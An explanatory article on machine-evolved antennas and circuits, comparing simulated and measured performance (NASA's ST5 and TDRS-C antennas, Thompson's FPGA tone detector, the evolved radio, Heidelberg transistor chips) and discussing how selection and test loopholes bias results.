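While the first antenna was going through flight qualification, the mission moved to a much lower orbit. The antenna now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic within 40° of straight up. The first antenna could not meet this new requirement because it had four identical arms, each rotated 90° from the next, and their waves cancelled directly overhead. NEC-4 had not predicted anything different, so the redesign is not evidence of a simulation error.

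The new search used a single arm to avoid the cancellation. The team also excluded branches because branching antennas had been difficult to make precisely enough. Building the antennas had revealed this tolerance problem even though the earlier search had tested randomly varied copies of each design. Those copies varied in angles and radii but not wire lengths, and the variations may have been smaller than the errors from bending and soldering wires by hand.

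The revised fitness function set gain targets of 2 dBic at most angles and −3 dBic near the zenith, which left a margin of about 2 dB for errors in simulation or manufacture. According to NASA's *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the team built and tested two new prototypes within a month of the change. Chamber tests confirmed that the chosen design met the new requirements.

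Engineers also measured pairs of antennas on a model of the satellite. Linden and colleagues report an efficiency of 38% with two conventional helical antennas, 80% with one helical and one evolved antenna, and 93% with two evolved antennas. The comparison is useful because a satellite's body can change an antenna's pattern. But it compares real antennas with each other rather than with their simulations, so it does not show how accurate NEC-4's predictions were for either design.

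### The TDRS-C antenna

Linden and colleagues evolved a Yagi antenna for another NASA satellite, TDRS-C, with crosses in place of rods so that it could handle circular polarization. The satellite needed 46 such antennas working together. The requirements included a gain above 15 dBic straight ahead and above 10 dBic at 20° to either side.

The team began with about 150 evolutionary runs, improved the best design from each by making small random changes, and then improved the best 23 again in the same way. The process could use up to about 25 million NEC-4 simulations. Most of the 23 finalists came very close to meeting the requirements, and one exceeded them.

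The team re-simulated that antenna in WIPL-D, which they considered more accurate, and adjusted it there with another evolutionary search. This probably improved the design but made WIPL-D a weaker check, because the search had selected the antenna partly for its score in WIPL-D, and errors in that program could have contributed to the score too. The prototype was the next independent test, and its measurements were "largely consistent with the simulation".

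The fitness function rewarded gain up to 15.25 dBic, 0.25 dB above the required 15, to allow for errors in the simulation. That margin is smaller than the 0.5 dB uncertainty on Linden's earlier range. With similar equipment, a measurement of 14.9 or 15.1 dBic would not prove whether such an antenna met the requirement. The prototype was also a single antenna, so testing it could not show how it would interact with its 45 neighbours.

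### Machine-designed hardware in 2025 and 2026

Recent projects usually combine a search with a neural network or another fast approximation, and several have produced working hardware. Askaripour, Bekasiewicz and Koziel (2026), in *Unsupervised Surrogate-Assisted Synthesis of Free-Form Planar Antenna Topologies for IoT Applications*, generated six patch antennas with irregular outlines, each defined by more than fifty dimensions. The antennas had bandwidths of 17% to 20%, compared with about 4% for an ordinary patch. In measurements, two of the six slightly missed the goal of keeping reflections below −10 dB.

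A miss this small has little practical effect. An antenna at −9.5 dB reflects 11.2% of the power instead of 10%, which lowers the transmitted power by about 0.06 dB. But the result is more informative than a general statement that simulation and measurement agreed, because it gives a failure rate for a clear standard. With only six antennas measured, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

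Koziel, Pietrenko-Dabrowska and Leifsson, in *Automated Antenna Design Using Computational Intelligence and Numerical Optimization* (2025), evolved four antennas from overlapping ellipses of metal and empty space. They searched with a coarse simulation that took about 20 seconds and did the final tuning with a finer one that took about a minute. They built two of the four, a compact antenna for a very wide band and one for three separate bands. They call the agreement with simulation satisfactory and attribute the minor differences to manufacturing and assembly.

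These were probably the more demanding designs, so nothing suggests that the team chose the easiest ones to build. The three-band antenna had already missed its target slightly in simulation. The explanation for the differences is reasonable, but a small error in the model is hard to rule out without measuring the finished antennas and simulating them with their actual dimensions.

*Multi-Solution Inverse Design of Pixelated Patch Antennas Using an Autoregressive Transformer* (Yun, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that places metal on a grid of 10 by 10 squares, one square at a time. The team trained it on 500,000 random patterns simulated in HFSS. They measured the radiation patterns of three different designs for 6 GHz, at 6.01, 5.99 and 6.02 GHz. If these were the frequencies at which the antennas worked best, all three were within about 0.3% of the target. Having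 several designs for one target also lets an engineer try another if one proves too sensitive to etching errors.

Search programs have also designed parts of high-frequency amplifiers and chips. In *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers*, Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026) used a neural network and a genetic algorithm to design a Doherty amplifier, which combines the outputs of two amplifiers to save energy. A pattern of metal pixels joins the two outputs. The finished amplifier delivered 44 dBm, about 25 watts, and its output varied by no more than 0.3 dB either way across its frequency range. If the simulation of the pixels had been badly wrong, the output would probably have varied much more.

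A search program at the University of Southern California tries thousands of changes to a chip layout and undoes those that don't help. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) reports that the program produces only layouts that existing factories can make, and that Tower Semiconductor has manufactured some of the chips. Manufacturing them confirms that the layout rules worked, but confirming the simulated performance requires measuring the chips' signals.

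A group at Princeton designs wireless chips in a similar way, and Princeton University (2025) says the results often outperform traditional chips. *Researchers used deep learning and an evolutionary algorithm to design chips* reports that the group built a handful of the designs and they worked. But The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* notes that the system can produce faulty arrangements, which human designers still have to correct. The successful chips are therefore evidence only about the designs people chose to build, not about everything the program proposed.

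### What a few successful prototypes can prove

Published prototypes probably make simulation look more accurate than it is. Teams usually build only their best few designs, often after other checks have removed the doubtful ones. Many designs are never built. For instance, Rather and colleagues left building their four pixel antennas to future work. A team whose prototype fails may also repair the model, try again, and publish only the version that worked.

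Suppose that 60% of evolved prototypes match their simulations, and that teams publish 95% of the successes but only 20% of the failures. Out of 100 prototypes, they would publish 57 successes and 8 failures, for an apparent success rate of 88%. Nobody knows the real percentages, and nobody can calculate them from a count of published successes. To estimate the true rate, a team would have to decide in advance which designs to build and then report every result.

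Building the highest scorer is still sensible if the aim is to find simulator errors, since selection favours overrated designs. But building several high scorers can yield a better design. In the earlier model with 10,000 candidates and equal variation in quality and error, the highest scorer has an expected true quality of 2.7. Building the five highest scorers and keeping the one that measures best raises this to about 3.3, provided the measurements are accurate.

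This calculation assumes that the five designs have unrelated errors. The top five from a single run are often closely related and may all depend on the same flaw, so taking them from separate runs is better. The Space Technology 5 team similarly built one antenna from each of two search methods.

A single working unit is also weak evidence about yield. Even at the 34% yield of the narrowband antenna in the tolerance example, a builder who made one copy would have about a one in three chance of success, and could improve those odds by trimming the wire until the antenna worked. The one NAND/NOR gate design that was fabricated in silicon is similarly weak evidence about other evolved designs. For circuits evolved directly on a chip, a single working unit is even weaker evidence, because the search may have relied on the peculiarities of that chip.

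### Finding the cause of a mismatch

When a prototype disagrees with its simulation, the engineer should first check the measurement. An easy way to do this is to measure an ordinary antenna with the same equipment, as Linden did with the conventional Yagi. If both antennas fall short of their simulations by a similar amount, the cause is probably something they share, such as the reference horn or the materials.

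The form of the mismatch can also suggest where to look.

| Mismatch | Likely causes | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The right curve at the wrong frequency | Wrong dimensions or board permittivity | Measure both and enter the real values |
| The right pattern but the wrong VSWR | Feed, connector or cable | Recalibrate the analyser and add the real feed to the model |
| Ripples as the antenna rotates | Edges of the ground plane, or echoes | Move the antenna and repeat; add the real ground plane |
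| Gain too low by the same amount in every direction | Heat loss, mismatch or reference error | Simulate real metal and correct for the VSWR |
| A completely different pattern | Bad joint or simulator error | Inspect the joints, then refine the mesh |

The spacing of the ripples can help identify their source. On Linden's square sheet, the nearest edges were 0.6 metres from the antenna, or 3.2 wavelengths at 1,600 MHz. Waves from the antenna and from the edges alternately add and cancel as the viewing angle changes, producing peaks about 18° apart near the zenith. A sheet twice as wide would produce peaks about 9° apart. Echoes from the surroundings usually change when the engineer moves the antenna, as Linden saw when moving the Yagis back and forth along a track.

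The engineer should add the real details to the model one at a time, because two corrections can cancel each other. Measured dimensions are good first details to add. The six-wire antenna worked best at a frequency 3% below the intended one, which would happen if all its wires were about 3% too long. If they measured only 1% too long, the engineer would need another cause to explain the rest of the shift, such as the angles between the wires.

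A correction to a simulation is more convincing if the engineer measured it than if they chose it to make the curves agree. Linden knew the size of the ground plane before simulating it, so the good match that followed is strong evidence for the explanation. Adjusting a board's permittivity until one resonance fits gives weaker evidence, because an error in the feed or the dimensions could produce the same shift. The engineer can test the adjusted value by using it to predict a second resonance or the behaviour of another antenna on the same board.

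If the simulation still doesn't match the measurements after the engineer has included the real feed, ground plane, materials and dimensions, a simulator error becomes much more likely. The engineer can then refine the mesh and try another solver on the as-built model. Re-simulating the other finalists with the corrected model before building another prototype is also worthwhile, because the correction may change which is best.

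## Scoring designs in both simulation and hardware

Engineers usually measure a prototype only after the search has finished, when a simulator error may already have influenced every generation. Programmable chips allow measurement during the search. They contain components joined by electronic switches, and a computer can change the switch settings to make a new circuit within seconds. A search can therefore score each candidate on the chip (intrinsic evolution) instead of in a simulator (extrinsic evolution), or use both (mixtrinsic evolution). The main experiments all involve circuits, because testing thousands of wire antennas would require building each one.

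### Circuits that stop working when they move

In the late 1990s, Stoica, Keymeulen and colleagues at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory made a chip with eight transistors and 24 switches, and simulated it in SPICE. *Evolutionary experiments with a fine-grained reconfigurable architecture* describes their search for a circuit whose output current rises and then falls in a bell-shaped curve as the input voltage increases. In simulation, evolution found several circuits that met the specification, but only a fraction of them worked on the chip. Circuits evolved on the chip also worked on other chips of the same type. The group concluded that only evolution in hardware appears to guarantee a working circuit.

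Layzell's *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (1998) gives one reason why simulated circuits fail in hardware. Most simulators give a common transistor, the BC109, a current gain of 350, but the gain of real ones varies from 200 to 800. If a circuit feeds 10 microamperes into this transistor and draws the amplified current through a 1-kilohm resistor from a 5-volt supply, the simulated output is 1.5 volts. With a gain of 200 it would be 3 volts, and with a gain of 800 almost zero. Human designers add components so that the amplifier works with any gain above a certain minimum. These components bring no advantage in an evolutionary search if every simulated transistor has a gain of exactly 350.

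Circuits evolved on a chip can also fail in a simulator. This matters even though the real circuit works, because an engineer who cannot simulate a circuit has no easy way to find out how it would behave at other temperatures, voltages or speeds. The failure may also mean that the circuit depends on something peculiar to the chip or the laboratory.

### A tone detector tied to one corner of a chip

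The best-known example is a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes the experiment, which used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic cells the user can configure and connect. The search could use only 100 of the chip's 4,096 cells, with no clock and no external timing components. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, so the circuit had to distinguish periods roughly 100,000 times longer than a cell's delay.

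To score a candidate, Thompson's equipment played five half-second bursts of each tone and measured how much the average output voltage differed between the two tones. The search scored 50 candidates in each of 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 in total, over two to three weeks. By about generation 4,100, the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

Thompson then held the outputs of individual cells constant to see which ones mattered. Some cells affected the result even though no wired path connected them to the output. Thompson suggests that they may have influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, which a circuit diagram would not normally show.

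Layzell reports that the circuit failed on another chip, and even in another area of the same chip. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) describes this more mildly as a loss of performance. The circuit also worked only over a temperature range of about ±5 °C. Thompson's measurements were accurate for that corner of that chip at that temperature, but the fitness function had never included tests in any other place. According to Layzell, a fairly small number of extra generations in the new location restored the circuit, so the failure would matter much less to someone who could retrain each chip than to a manufacturer who wanted to copy the design.

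Thompson next scored each candidate on several chips, each at a different temperature. Layzell considered this the only practical way to cover a wide temperature range without restricting the design in advance, because a chip cannot safely warm up and cool down during a test lasting a few seconds. Whitley and colleagues describe the resulting equipment, which Thompson called the Evolvatron, as a way to expose circuits to a range of controlled conditions while they evolved. Measuring five chips one after another would extend a two-week search to ten weeks, but measuring them at the same time would add almost nothing.

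Scoring a design in both simulation and hardware resembles scoring it on randomly varied copies, except that the variation is real and the engineer does not have to guess its distribution. However, Layzell worried that it would stop evolution from using physical effects that engineers had not yet discovered, and Thompson's circuit may have relied mainly on such an effect.

Modern chips still vary enough to cause this problem. Whitley and colleagues took an oscillator that was designed by hand, not tuned to one chip by a search, and loaded it onto four FPGAs of the same model at room temperature. Its frequency ranged from 9.37 to 9.91 megahertz, a spread of almost 6%.

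### Loopholes in a hardware test

A real circuit obeys the laws of physics, so a hardware test cannot contain a simulator error. It can still reward the wrong thing. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe an attempt to evolve a 25-kilohertz oscillator from ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. If the measured frequency f was above 60 hertz, the score was

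fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where a is the amplitude of the output, k is a constant, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings. The middle factor rewarded a steady frequency. Layzell had added the amplitude term because random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so the early generations needed some other way to improve. As a result, a circuit that merely amplified noise could also earn points.

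Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. But some high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably and were instead amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. These signals scored well because they were steady enough over the 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at 25 kilohertz, covered by the 20 readings. The tracks of the circuit board served as the antenna. They connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 megohms, which let the circuit respond to very weak signals.

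The table lists other cases in which a circuit's score or operation depended on its surroundings or on a weakness in the test.

| Circuit | What it depended on | How the researchers found out |
|---|---|---|
| Supposed 25-kilohertz oscillators | Radio signals from nearby computers | They examined the output with an oscilloscope |
| Circuits from Layzell's earlier experiments | A path to ground through the oscilloscope itself | They unplugged the oscilloscope |
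| Some of the real oscillators | A soldering iron on a nearby bench staying plugged in | Someone unplugged it |
| Whitley's pulse generator | A counter that ignored the spacing between pulses | They recorded the waveform |

The pulse generator had a perfect score because it produced the right number of pulses in one second. The pulses came at irregular intervals, and later counts missed the target by up to 100 hertz. Thompson had a similar problem before the successful run. The circuit that averaged the output voltage responded slightly differently to the two tones, so a candidate that copied its input to its output earned a small positive score, and the search could not improve on it. Thompson corrected this with two calibration constants that differ by 0.7%.

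A failed SPICE simulation could not have separated the evolved radios from the real oscillators. The radios relied on signals from nearby computers, which SPICE does not model, so they would have failed in simulation. But the real oscillators also failed to oscillate when Bird and Layzell's group simulated them, even with all the stray capacitance the group expected in the hardware. Moving the board to a shielded box probably could have separated the two, because a radio would lose its signal while an oscillator would keep running.

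Simulation was more useful for explaining a failure the researchers had already found. The circuits that stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope worked in SPICE if the model included a resistor in place of the oscilloscope. This is good evidence that all they needed from the oscilloscope was its 10-megohm connection to ground.

Replacing parts is another kind of relocation. Swapping the transistors in an oscillator for nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30%. The circuit did oscillate, but it met its specification only with one particular set of transistors.

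A hardware test can leave many conditions fixed without anyone noticing, as the soldering iron case shows. The affected oscillators worked again after the computer reloaded them, whether the iron was on or off. But they failed if the computer set the switches in a different order, apparently because they needed electric charge left by the original order. A simulator starts each candidate from a state the engineer chooses, whereas on a chip one candidate can leave charge that affects the next. Thompson reset the FPGA before every test to prevent this.

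### Heidelberg circuits that failed in simulation

The largest comparison between hardware and simulation is in Trefzer's *Evolution of Transistor Circuits* (2006), which used a chip with 256 programmable transistors made at the University of Heidelberg. Trefzer evolved comparators and six kinds of logic gate on the chip, with 50 runs for each task, then simulated the best circuit from every run in SPICE.

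Mrazek and Vasicek report that about 50% of these circuits failed in simulation. Trefzer reports that 50% to 70% of the logic gates failed. About half of the comparators failed in a steady-state simulation, and about three quarters failed in a simulation that followed the voltages over time.

These figures probably overstate how many good circuits failed to transfer. They include the best circuit from every run, even runs that never found a good circuit on the chip, which were common for the XOR and XNOR gates. The simulation over time also left out the chip's stray capacitance, so some circuits may have failed because the model was incomplete. *New Genetic Operators to Facilitate Understanding of Evolved Transistor Circuits*, an earlier study by Trefzer, Langeheine and colleagues, found that about 30% of evolved gates did not work at all in simulation. Counting only gates that did not work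 at all is a stricter definition of failure, which may account for much of the difference.

The comparison was possible only because the search was restricted to circuits with no unconnected terminals. In its simplest form, the search often left transistor terminals unconnected, and SPICE cannot calculate a voltage for a point that connects to nothing. Trefzer therefore used a method that adds or removes connections in complete paths. For comparators, this made good solutions on the chip somewhat rarer, but the circuits used fewer transistors and SPICE could simulate them.

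Trefzer attributes most of the failures to circuits that joined their input signals directly instead of using them to control transistors. On the chip, every connection passes through switches that have some resistance. If two inputs V₁ and V₂ meet at a point through equal resistances, and little current flows away from it, the voltage there is

V = (V₁ + V₂) / 2

When two inputs of 0 or 5 volts are connected through switches to one wire, the wire sits at 0, 2.5 or 5 volts. An inverter that switches at 3.5 volts would then give a low output only when both inputs are high, so the whole circuit would act as a NAND gate. This works only because the switches have resistance. If the simulation leaves that out, differing inputs put two voltages on the same wire, and the calculation has no sensible answer.

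Trefzer's main simulations included an average resistance for each switch, because preliminary tests without it had generally failed. One evolved circuit behaved as a rough comparator on the chip and in the simulation with switch resistance, but as an inverter in a simulation of the transistors alone.

Moving the circuits to other chips would not have revealed this dependence. The logic gates worked equally well on three copies of the Heidelberg chip because all three had the same switches. The comparators did slightly worse on the two new chips, with about 150 to 250 millivolts of additional error. In Thompson's experiment, moving the circuit did expose the problem. The tasks probably explain the difference. Thompson's circuit had to measure time without any timing components, so there was little alternative to using some subtle property of the chip, while a logic gate only has to settle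 at one of two voltages.

The best NAND, AND and OR gates worked both on the chip and in a simulation with transistors alone, but Trefzer warns that they could cause problems in a larger circuit because they alter the voltages at their own inputs. Neither test could reveal this fault, because the chip's input amplifiers were strong enough to hold those voltages steady and SPICE's ideal voltage sources can supply any current. The evolved AND gate in the 2004 study described earlier, which could not drive a copy of itself, had the same weakness.

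### Mixing simulation and hardware during the search

If hardware and simulation have different loopholes, a circuit that scores well in both is less likely to depend on a loophole in either. *Mixtrinsic Evolution* (Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen, 2000) tested this idea by evolving an AND gate on a chip cell with eight transistors. Each run had 30 candidates and lasted 30 generations.

| How the search scored candidates | Runs | Result |
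|---|---|---|
| In simulation only | About 20 | The highest scorer of the run shown failed on the chip, but another good circuit worked |
| On the chip only | About 20 | The circuit shown failed in simulation |
| In both, with the two scores averaged | 5 | The six best circuits behaved similarly in both |
| In one or the other, chosen at random | 5 | The six best circuits behaved similarly in both |

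The first row is a small example of selection favouring error. Of two good circuits in the final generation, only the one with the better simulated score failed on the chip.

Random assignment needs only one test per candidate, and it works because good circuits have to survive for many generations. Suppose a circuit works on the chip but not in simulation, and each generation it has a 50% chance of being tested in either. The chance that it is never simulated in ten generations is 0.5^10, or about one in 1,000. The search can save time by using the faster test more often, but this weakens the check. If 90% of the tests are on the chip, the same circuit has a 35% chance of going ten generations without being simulated.

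Splitting the candidates between simulation and hardware can save a lot of time. In their earlier search on this type of chip, Stoica and colleagues spent about 20 minutes simulating candidates on a supercomputer, and they estimated that testing them in hardware would take 5 seconds. At those speeds, testing every candidate both ways would take slightly over 20 minutes, while testing half in simulation and half in hardware would take about 10 minutes.

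Averaging the simulation and hardware scores has the same weakness as averaging scores across varied copies of a design, because a very high score can make up for a poor one. Using the lower of the two scores would avoid this. Stoica and colleagues used an average, which was apparently good enough for an AND gate, but on a harder task more circuits might have one excellent score and one poor one.

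The experiment is encouraging but small. All ten mixed runs apparently succeeded, which supports a success rate of at least 74% with 95% confidence. The six best circuits in a run are close relatives, so they add little further evidence. Stoica and colleagues give examples but no failure rate for the runs that used only simulation or only hardware, so readers can't calculate how much mixing improved the success rate.

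They also tried the reverse, which they call divergent evolution, and rewarded circuits for behaving differently in hardware and in simulation. One version of the score was

fitness = hardware score / simulator score

In preliminary runs, this produced circuits that worked on the chip but failed in SPICE. Inverting the fraction would instead reward designs that work only in simulation. A collection of these would provide the unusual test cases needed to check whether two simulators share the same errors.

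An engineer without a programmable chip could apply the same scheme to two software models, such as SPICE's simple and detailed transistor formulas, and test most candidates on the faster one. A circuit that relied on an error in the simple model alone would then be unlikely to survive. But the scheme would not catch circuits that exploit an omission common to both models, so it would only partly replace testing on hardware.

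### Using a check in the search or saving it for the end

Once a search selects designs by their performance on a check, passing that check is much weaker evidence that the winner is good. The earlier model of selection shows how large the effect can be. Let Q be a circuit's true quality, meaning its performance on any chip in any room. The simulator has its usual error, and the hardware test has one too, which includes the peculiarities of a single chip and its surroundings. If the two errors are unrelated and both vary as much as Q, the best of 10,000 candidates has these average values:

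| | Hardware test saved for the winner | Both scores averaged during the search |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator score | 5.45 | 4.72 |
| Hardware score | 2.72 | 4.72 |
| True quality | 2.72 | 3.14 |

As with two solvers, using both tests in the search finds a better circuit. But both tests then score it at 4.72, and an engineer could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation, although a third of each score is error. Saving the hardware test until the end gives a worse circuit but an unbiased measurement of it. To get both advantages, the engineer can use one chip during the search and keep another for the final test. On a new chip in a different room, the better circuit would score about 3.14.

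The mixtrinsic experiments had no such separate test. Stoica and colleagues checked the final circuits in simulation and in hardware, the same two tests used to select them, so the agreement was close to what the search had selected for. The check was slightly more independent in the runs with random assignment, because each circuit had most recently been tested in only one of the two. Connecting the AND gates to weaker inputs would have been a new test, and Trefzer's results suggest that some of the gates might have failed it.

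In *Intrinsic Evolution of Quasi DC Solutions for Transistor Level Analog Electronic Circuits*, Langeheine, Meier and Schemmel varied some test conditions during the search and others only afterwards. They made 90 runs on the Heidelberg chip for each of five logic gates. They applied the values of one input voltage in rising order in 30 of the runs and in random order in the other 60. They then put the best circuit from each run through 12 more tests, six on the original chip and six on a second one. These tests included rising, falling and random voltages, and swapping the two inputs.

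Many circuits evolved with the fixed order did badly when the order changed, although a few passed every test. Random order takes no extra time, so it makes sense to include it in the search. Good results on the second chip are much more convincing because that chip was not used in the search. They are slightly less convincing when the researchers use the same tests to pick the best of 90 circuits, and a third chip would then give a fairer test of the winner.

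How long a run takes also affects the choice. The Heidelberg system tested about 118 candidates per second, so a run of 250,000 took around 35 minutes. If half of all runs fail a check done only at the end, the engineer needs two runs on average to get a design that passes, which takes a little over an hour. For a search as slow as Thompson's, two runs would take four to six weeks.

The contrast is greater when success is rare. At least four of Trefzer's 50 comparators worked about equally well on the chip and in both kinds of simulation. At four in 50, an engineer would need 12 or 13 runs to find one, which would take about seven hours at the Heidelberg speed and at least six months at Thompson's. Late failures are easy to tolerate at the Heidelberg speed, but at Thompson's it is worth putting the check into the search, even if another check is needed afterwards.

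A saved check also becomes less reliable if an engineer repeats the search until a result passes. If a bad circuit has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 bad circuits will pass. A pass after 19 failures is therefore weaker evidence than a pass on the first attempt, and the engineer should test that circuit under a condition that none of the others faced.
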